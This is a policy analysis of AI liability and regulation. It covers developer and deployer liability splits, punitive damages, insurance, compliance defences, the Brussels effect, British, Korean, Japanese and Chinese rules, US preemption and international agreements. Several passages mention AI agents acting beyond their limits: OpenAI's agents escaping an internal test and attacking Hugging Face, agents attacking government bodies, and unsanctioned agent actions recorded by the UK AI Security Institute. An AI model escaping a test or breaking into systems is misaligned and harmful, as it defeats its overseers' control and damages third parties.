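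When an AI agent is involved, it can also be unclear who acted. In August 2026 Techdirt reported a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent. A company therefore cannot simply blame its agent, but a court may still have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user acted.

Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue the developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers had published certain technical documents. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies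 whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc notes.

### A claim for $10 million

Suppose a court awards the patient $10 million and finds the model developer 60% responsible and the hospital, as deployer, 40%. The hospital is bankrupt and can pay nothing. The last row of the table assumes that $7 million of the award is for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income, and $3 million is for pain and suffering.

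| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its own share | $6 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| California's rule for negligence | $8.8 million | $0 | $1.2 million |

California makes the parties jointly liable for economic losses but not for pain and suffering. The developer therefore pays all of the $7 million in economic losses and 60% of the $3 million for pain and suffering, which is $1.8 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer would have the right to recover $4 million from the hospital, but it could not collect if the hospital had no money.

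Either someone blameless bears the missing $4 million or someone partly to blame pays more than its share. The second seems fairer, and it also gives the developer a reason to check that its customers are competent and insured. But joint liability is harsh when a developer that was 5% responsible has to pay for everyone else, so some states limit it. In Texas, it generally applies only to a defendant more than 50% responsible. The developer in the $10 million case is above that threshold, so it would still owe the full amount.

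In the EU, the split might not matter to the patient. If a defect in the model injured her, the developer would owe her full compensation under the directive, even if the hospital also made mistakes. The developer could then pursue the hospital under national law. The directive also bars companies from limiting their liability to victims by contract, so the developer could not protect itself with a clause making its customer responsible for all outputs. But a company that uses a small supplier's software can agree not to seek repayment from the supplier, though the victim can still sue both.

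### Harms larger than the company

Liability is much less effective against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. The company in the earlier example had $100 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so its expected liability was $100 million, less than the $200 million safeguard would cost. Joint liability would not solve this unless the other companies in the chain could pay the remaining $900 billion.

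The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company causes a smaller accident, it should also be charged for such risks through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Suppose the same flaw has a 50% chance of first causing a $10 million accident. The company faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $900 billion in harm that it could not pay for, which is an expected harm of $900 million. Punitive damages of $1.8 billion after the small accident would add $900 million to the company's expected costs, which would make the safeguard clearly worth buying.

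American courts would probably not allow an award that large. It is 180 times the $10 million in compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that few awards above nine times compensation will satisfy the Constitution. At nine times, the award would be $90 million and the company's total expected liability about $150 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. Punitive damages can help with moderately large harms, but for the worst ones a legislature needs rules that apply before the accident.

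### Whether insurance can fill the gap

If compulsory insurance covered the hospital's $4 million share of the $10 million claim, the patient would recover everything under any of the three rules, and the developer would pay only $6 million. An insurer also has a reason to check on its customers. It might offer a lower premium to a hospital that tests each update, or refuse to cover an agent that can change patients' priority without approval. But if premiums did not depend on such precautions, insurance could make a company less careful, because the insurer would pay for its mistakes.

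Catastrophic risk is much harder to insure. Insurers set premiums from past losses and rely on claims arriving at different times from different customers. There is no record of AI catastrophes, and one faulty model could harm thousands of an insurer's customers on the same day. Some insurers are already reducing their cover for ordinary AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies.

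The American system of nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. Plant operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability to about that amount. A fund of the same size for AI developers would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion disaster. It would still pay for much more than most companies could individually, and it would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. A legislature should be wary of copying the limit on liability, which removes some of the operator's incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

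The EU directive does not require insurance, but by December 2030 the Commission must report on whether companies can get it. If victims cannot collect because the liable companies are bankrupt, member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

### Whether compliance should protect a developer from lawsuits

A developer that follows the law can still lose a lawsuit. Under the EU directive, compliance is a defence only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example if a regulator ordered a company to add a filter and the filter caused the injury. In the United States, compliance with safety rules is usually evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still decide that it should have done more.

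Full protection from liability makes more sense when a regulator has examined the product thoroughly. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks many state lawsuits over their design. The court noted that the regulator spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. SB 53 involves no such review, so protecting a developer because it had followed its own framework would let the developer decide how much care it owed the people it harmed.

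A legislature could instead exempt developers only from punitive damages if they had met a specific state standard and told the regulator everything they knew about the danger. They would still have to compensate victims, so the law would reward compliance without making victims bear the cost of a mistaken standard.

### Whether published safety documents discourage candour

If a developer publishes a test showing that its safeguards sometimes fail, people who later sue it can use the test as evidence that it knew about the problem. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to test less or describe the results vaguely. Keeping incident reports confidential does not remove this risk, because a court may still order the developer to hand over its own copy.

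Keeping quiet has legal risks too. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If liability depended only on what a company actually knew, companies could use this kind of defence to benefit from not looking. Under negligence law, it also matters what the company should have known. The EU directive is stricter. A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the manufacturer knew. Member states can remove even this defence for some products.

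Experience in medicine suggests that candour need not lead to more lawsuits. One study found that new claims against the University of Michigan's health system fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits after it began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the fall. A hospital that apologises to one patient is also in a different position from a developer facing thousands of claimants. Even so, this is better evidence than any yet produced about AI companies.

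The law can also protect some documents without hiding the facts. American courts generally do not allow a claimant to use a repair made after an accident as proof that the product was defective. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although claimants can use the underlying facts. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's analysis of a near miss out of court if the developer reported it promptly and in full. Claimants could still obtain the logs and test results and question the engineers, including about facts in the report.

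## Why jurisdictions may converge, and what keeps them apart

A fine or a court order usually applies only within one jurisdiction, but a frontier developer offers much the same model in California, the European Union and South Korea. One set of duties would be cheaper for it to follow than ten, and the public would also gain if a company could not escape a duty by moving its head office. There are several reasons to expect laws to converge, or grow more alike. But regulators in different places can enforce the same wording very differently, and companies can behave the same way everywhere even where the laws differ.

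### The same few companies in every market

When British MPs opened an inquiry into AI safety in October 2026, the industry witnesses came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A legislature almost anywhere would call the same companies. Officials in different countries therefore read the same system cards, hear the same objections, and can find out what a company already does for another government. If a developer publishes a safety framework for California, it cannot easily claim elsewhere that writing one is impossible.

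However, governments differ in how easily they can reach the companies and in what they fear losing. California's attorney general can subpoena records from developers based in the state, while Kenya's government may have nobody local to question. Chinese developers of open-weight models may have no staff or property in many of the countries where people use their models. Governments with frontier developers at home worry that the companies will leave, while those without them worry about losing access to the models.

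### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A company that sells in the EU may follow an EU rule everywhere if making a separate European version is expensive. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung distinguished this effect on companies from a second one, in which other governments copy EU law. They tentatively expected parts of the AI Act to have both effects, with the first most likely for the high-risk systems of large American firms. They wrote before the EU added duties on general-purpose models to the Act.

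A developer would apply one jurisdiction's rule worldwide if that cost less than limiting it to that jurisdiction. In an invented example, the EU requires a safeguard, and using it outside Europe as well would cost a developer $20 million a year in lost sales. If the developer has to train the safeguard into the weights, keeping a separate European model might cost $30 million a year, so the developer would use the safeguard everywhere. If the safeguard is a filter that the developer can switch on by location, keeping it to Europe might cost only $1 million, so customers elsewhere would not get it.

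Schwab and colleagues describe two views of how this applies to AI. One is that most AI compliance consists of documents, so a provider can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so varying them by market is expensive. Both can be right, because the Code contains both kinds of duty. Securing the model's weights protects customers everywhere, while only the AI Office learns from a confidential report submitted to it. Public documents are a third case, because anyone in the world can read a framework that a company has published for California.

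The evidence since 2022 is mixed. Several developers published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, but it is unclear which deadline mattered more. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect, until December 2027 at the earliest.

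Companies can also sell later in Europe or not at all, an option the theory tends to underrate. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States. They neither delayed nor withheld the other 89%, which is fairly good evidence that they want the European market.

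### Copied text

Copying is the easiest mechanism of convergence to document. New York replaced much of its own RAISE Act with California's language, including the revenue test for large developers, and both New York and Illinois use California's definition of a reportable incident. President Biden had earlier used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same threshold is now in the laws of three states and South Korea.

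A legislature that copies another's law saves drafting time and faces less lobbying from companies that already have the same duties, but it also copies the law's mistakes. Under all three state laws, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt. California's law and the EU's share another gap, according to an earlier comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues. Neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If an agent broke into 50 small companies in a month, each break-in could be judged too minor to report, and the regulator could hear of none of them.

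Legislators rarely copy another jurisdiction's law in full. New York shortened the reporting deadline and created an office with technical staff, and Illinois added annual audits. These changes make the laws less uniform, but they also give later legislatures better provisions to copy.

### Company frameworks and summit promises

The rules in several jurisdictions grew out of safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to write them, and the EU's Code and the state laws then turned versions of this practice into duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes this as an emerging global convergence that could include China. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. It covers hacking,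 biological threats and loss of control, much like the American frameworks.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also committed in December 2024 to assess the safety of models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five more signed an updated version that also mentioned misuse in "frontier fields".

The weakness of this mechanism is that the company frameworks it starts from keep changing. When American companies weakened their pledges to pause, they also slightly weakened every law that relies on company frameworks, without any legislature voting on it. The paper on China also recommends that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory, so they had not yet done so. The paper makes a much stronger case that ideas are converging than that laws are.

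### Shared incidents

A disaster in one country can lead many countries to adopt new rules. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, and the Soviet Union at first told nobody. By September, governments had agreed a treaty that requires countries to notify each other of such accidents.

The Hugging Face attack had some of this effect. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting rules applied to such incidents. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), mentions no British victim. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) noted that by October there were also reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and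 Canada. The UK's AI Security Institute itself recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs.

But governments responded to these events with the legal means available to them. California sued under its consumer and nuisance laws, the European Commission asked questions under the AI Act, Australia planned a new regulator, and Britain considered using a cybersecurity bill. If these responses become permanent, the four jurisdictions will have different regulatory systems even though they were responding to the same attack.

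### Accepting compliance with another authority's rules

Laws do not have to match if regulators accept filings made under each other's rules. SB 53 allows this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may let a developer report under a federal rule instead, provided that rule is substantially equivalent or stricter and is intended to address catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, so a federal report might well qualify.

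EU law offers less basis for convergence. Schwab and colleagues point out that even following the EU's own Code of Practice does not create a legal presumption that a provider has complied. Only an official EU standard would do that, and there is none yet for general-purpose models. The AI Act also has no rule that would let the Commission treat a Californian framework as equivalent.

Aviation shows the benefit and the danger of regulators relying on each other's approvals. For decades European and American regulators largely did so for new aircraft, which spared manufacturers from proving everything twice. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, it emerged that the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. The European regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI regulator that accepts a foreign audit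 needs to know who did the work and how well, because otherwise developers will file wherever the checks are weakest.

### Twenty middle powers

Most comparisons of AI law look at the United States, the EU and China. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but influence how people use or regulate frontier models. The twenty are the EU and nineteen countries, including France, Japan, South Korea, Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates.

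Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for rules aimed at general-purpose AI. They read the legal texts rather than summaries or news reports, and recorded each relevant provision in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. An outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

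The search produced 101 legal and policy documents.

| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
| Binding documents that define general-purpose AI or something similar | 5 of 20 |
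| Jurisdictions with a binding, economy-wide duty on model developers to assess systemic risk | 2 of 20 (the EU and South Korea) |
| Jurisdictions with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models | 1 of 20 (the EU) |

Governments mostly agree on which topics to cover, but they place few duties on developers. Of the provisions on risk assessment, 46% make a public authority responsible for the assessment, but none of these has the authority assess a model before release. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority, so a company or ministry can usually complete an assessment and keep the result to itself. Four-fifths of the bodies in charge had their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue.

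The researchers built their four areas partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU's top score is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. They counted sections of text, which is a poor measure of how strict those sections are, and did not observe what companies or officials do. Their definition of incident reporting also excludes near misses. The main finding still holds, because a more generous method would probably not count guidance as binding law.

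More binding duties may be coming. Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria all have bills that would make providers assess risks. South Africa, however, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, which left it with no provisions in any of the four areas.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's law comes closest to the EU's in design. Both use a compute threshold and let an authority bring particular models under the rules. The Korean duties to assess and manage risk apply to "AI business operators", which include companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative.

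Japan has chosen to rely on persuasion in its AI Promotion Act of 2025. Under the Act, companies are asked to cooperate with the government, and officials can investigate problems and give advice but cannot impose fines. According to the mapping, Japan has provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. The government can still influence companies, since few large firms want a public dispute with a ministry, but it has few ways to act against a developer that ignores its advice.

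Since August 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Western governments are still debating such a requirement. China's assessments mainly concern content, so a model that is good at designing weapons could still pass. Providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, such as discrimination and unreliable service.

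That may change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). China already has the registration system and the officials, so it could extend its existing assessments to catastrophic risks fairly quickly.

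### The same words, enforced differently

Japan, South Korea and the EU all have texts that call on developers to assess serious risks. The table shows what each of five governments can do if a developer does not do so.

| Jurisdiction | Must a frontier developer assess severe risks? | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or removal from the market |
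| South Korea | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | An order to correct the problem, then a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | Guidance only | Official advice |
| China | A security assessment for some public services, mainly about content | Regulators can suspend the service |
| UK | No | Nothing |

South Korea's written rules are close to the EU's, but a company that dislikes both laws has far more reason to obey the European one. The developer with $40 billion in annual turnover from the earlier examples would take in enough revenue to cover the maximum Korean fine in about 16 seconds, and the ministry is generally not imposing fines in the first year.

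Jurisdictions that adopt identical texts can still interpret them differently. Officials in California decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a report. New York will apply the same definition from January 2027, and its new office could read "materially increased catastrophic risk" more broadly. A developer would then have to report an incident to New York that it did not have to report to California. The states could avoid this by publishing joint guidance with examples, which needs no new law.

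### Preemption in the United States

Congress could end the differences between states by overriding their laws, which is called preemption. A federal law could either set a minimum and let states go further, as the federal minimum wage does, or stop states from regulating the subject at all.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, would take the second approach for three years by barring states from enforcing laws on the development of AI models. The obvious targets are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, along with AB 1 and SB 27 if California passes them. Supporters reasonably argue that a company should not face fifty versions of the same duty. The draft would also add federal duties, including regular outside checks, that are stricter than most current state requirements.

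The line between developing a model and using it would cause disputes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test, so a duty to report the escape arguably regulates development. OpenAI might argue that California's lawsuit also regulates development, even though the suit relies on laws that apply to every business.

The timing of a federal bar on state laws matters just as much. If Congress passed the bar in June 2027 and the federal agency finished its rules in December 2028, states could not enforce their laws for eighteen months, and no federal rules would be in place. Congress could prevent this gap by starting the bar only when the federal duties take effect. It could prevent a later gap by letting state law return if the agency stops enforcing those duties.

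The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties similar to those in state laws. When a federal law leaves preemption unclear, courts ask whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Different reporting deadlines are easy to reconcile, because a company can meet them all by following the shortest. A state cap on AI research would be much more likely to be preempted if Congress had decided to rely on disclosure.

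In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that displacing those laws generally takes an act of Congress. Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

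The elections of November 2026 did not settle whether federal law will preempt state AI laws. Supporters of preemption will have to start again in the new Congress, and they will need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. California may act first, because its next governor has promised quick action on AI. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a single federal law, but it also means that states would lose more if Congress passed one.

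### Britain since 2024

Britain proposed binding requirements before most other countries and still has none. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, Labour said in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not name a bill. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill either.

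According to Breese, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later said Britain did not need one because it had effectively banned superintelligence already, partly through copyright law that made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer at the firm CMS replied that this overstated the position. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from copyright owners, which is different from a ban. A larger flaw in the argument is that British copyright law does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in Britain.

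The government's position became less clear in October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. The minister mentioned the reporting of near misses and said the government was considering how to guard against loss of control of AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy, health and water. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow, so most of the detail would come later.

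Smith, a critic of the clause, says it could apply to a foreign developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer could then count as a critical supplier. The government could inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test its models, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objects that ministers introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day of real scrutiny. That is a fair complaint. The clause is also an odd way to choose which developers to regulate, because whether the law covered a frontier model would depend on which British companies happened to use it.

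The rest of the bill is an example of convergence. It would require a first notification of a cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, the same deadlines as the EU's cybersecurity directive. It would also cover some incidents that have not yet disrupted a service. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

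Two parliamentary committees want stronger regulation. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems", and that developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations using AI. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legislation to close the ten gaps it had identified, and for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

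### Whether one country can pass a law

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, answered these calls in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, and that no country could legislate for this by itself (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the models (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

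Set out in full, Reynolds's argument needs four premises:

1. Companies develop frontier models abroad, so a British law could not control how they do it.
2. If Britain passed a law, developers would delay their models there or withhold them.
3. Losing the models would cost Britain more than the law would gain.
4. A law is not worth having unless other countries pass one too.

Most development happens outside Britain. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes Reynolds's point that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China. But Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its head office in London, so a British law could apply directly to some frontier research. The EU is in much the same position. Its leading developer, Mistral, is below California's threshold, and the EU regulates the others through its market. It can demand documents,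 evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from sale without controlling the training site.

The claim that developers would withhold their models most needs evidence. The research Smith cites found that they had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain, which has no frontier law, and 11% in the EU, which has one. If a British law raised the British rate to the European one, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That may overstate the effect of the AI Act, because the EU also has stricter rules on competition and online platforms. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a company gives up less by leaving Britain.

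Whether a developer would leave Britain would depend on what the law required. Suppose it makes £300 million a year in profit there. If complying with the law cost £10 million a year, leaving would make the developer £290 million a year worse off than staying. If the law only required it to send the British government the framework and incident reports it already prepares for California and the EU, complying would cost almost nothing. But if the law made it wait several months for a government test, it might well release the model elsewhere in the meantime.

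The AI Security Institute now tests American models before release by agreement with the companies. Officials' narrower fear, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin, is that a new regulator might make companies less willing to allow this. This valuable access also depends on Washington, and Narayan told Parliament that Britain had been working with both the companies and the American government to keep it. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American firms. But access that a company can withdraw whenever it dislikes a British policy is also an unreliable basis for national security. A law could reduce the risk of losing access by keeping the institute separate from the regulator and leaving its testing agreements as they are.

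Reynolds's third premise, that losing the models would do more harm than the law would do good, holds only if the loss is large. A British hospital or bank that could not use the best models would be less productive and perhaps less secure, since companies increasingly use AI to find flaws in their own software. These harms are a good reason to avoid a law only if it is burdensome enough to drive developers away.

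South Korea and California each passed a law on their own. Reynolds is right that neither law eliminated the risks, and that California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But few laws eliminate the risks they address, and SB 53 has at least made companies publish frameworks that outsiders can hold them to. Britain would also not be acting alone now, because it would be joining the EU, South Korea and three American states, and it could copy the duties they share.

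Reynolds's own government has also undercut his conclusion. The clause it tabled in October would give ministers power over AI companies anywhere in the world, including the power to require tests. If such a power would not drive developers away, a narrower law written for frontier developers probably would not either. The argument remains strongest against compulsory testing before release, the proposal Reynolds was asked about, and is much weaker against registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

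### International agreements

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. It covers AI in general, with a focus on human rights. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their mapping because it gives the countries that join no duties specific to general-purpose models.

Britain hopes to do more in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised a "new global code" for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one. A code would probably be voluntary, while a convention would bind the countries that ratified it. The G20 works by consensus, so any member could weaken either. For the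 United States to join a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate must also support it.

Canada has proposed an international stability board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis and Mark Carney chaired before entering Canadian politics. That board monitors risks to the financial system, coordinates standards and reviews how well its members apply them. It cannot force countries to act, but it helped bring about tougher rules for the largest banks because members wrote the agreed standards into their own laws. An AI board could do the same for test methods and incident reports. However, bank regulators could already demand a bank's books, and most governments have no such power over frontier developers.

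There are reasons to doubt that any of this will succeed. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study that argues coordination will stay blocked while private companies hold the data on what models can do and the great powers refuse binding commitments, and that progress is likely only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. They also cite Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers cannot constrain American developers and should focus on how people use AI in their own countries. His advice is sensible for a country with little market power, but it does not help with harm that starts inside a foreign laboratory, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal did.

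Compliance is also hard to verify. A government can count missiles by satellite, but it cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Companies have said they would pause only if their rivals' pause could be verified, and governments are likely to insist on the same. Narayan said in October that Britain would explore how its hardware expertise could help verify claims about AI development. Until verification methods work, countries can more easily agree to share information than to limit research.

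The United States and China have started there. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements published after the talks.

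The incident channel is more useful than the guardrails because both sides can use it before they agree on anything else. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to learn quickly that it was an accident. The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents addressed a similar problem, and both the United States and the Soviet Union joined it. An AI version could be short, covering only which incidents governments must report, how many hours they have to do so, and which office in each country receives the reports. The United States would also need a law requiring developers to report such incidents to the federal government, and no federal law clearly does that yet.
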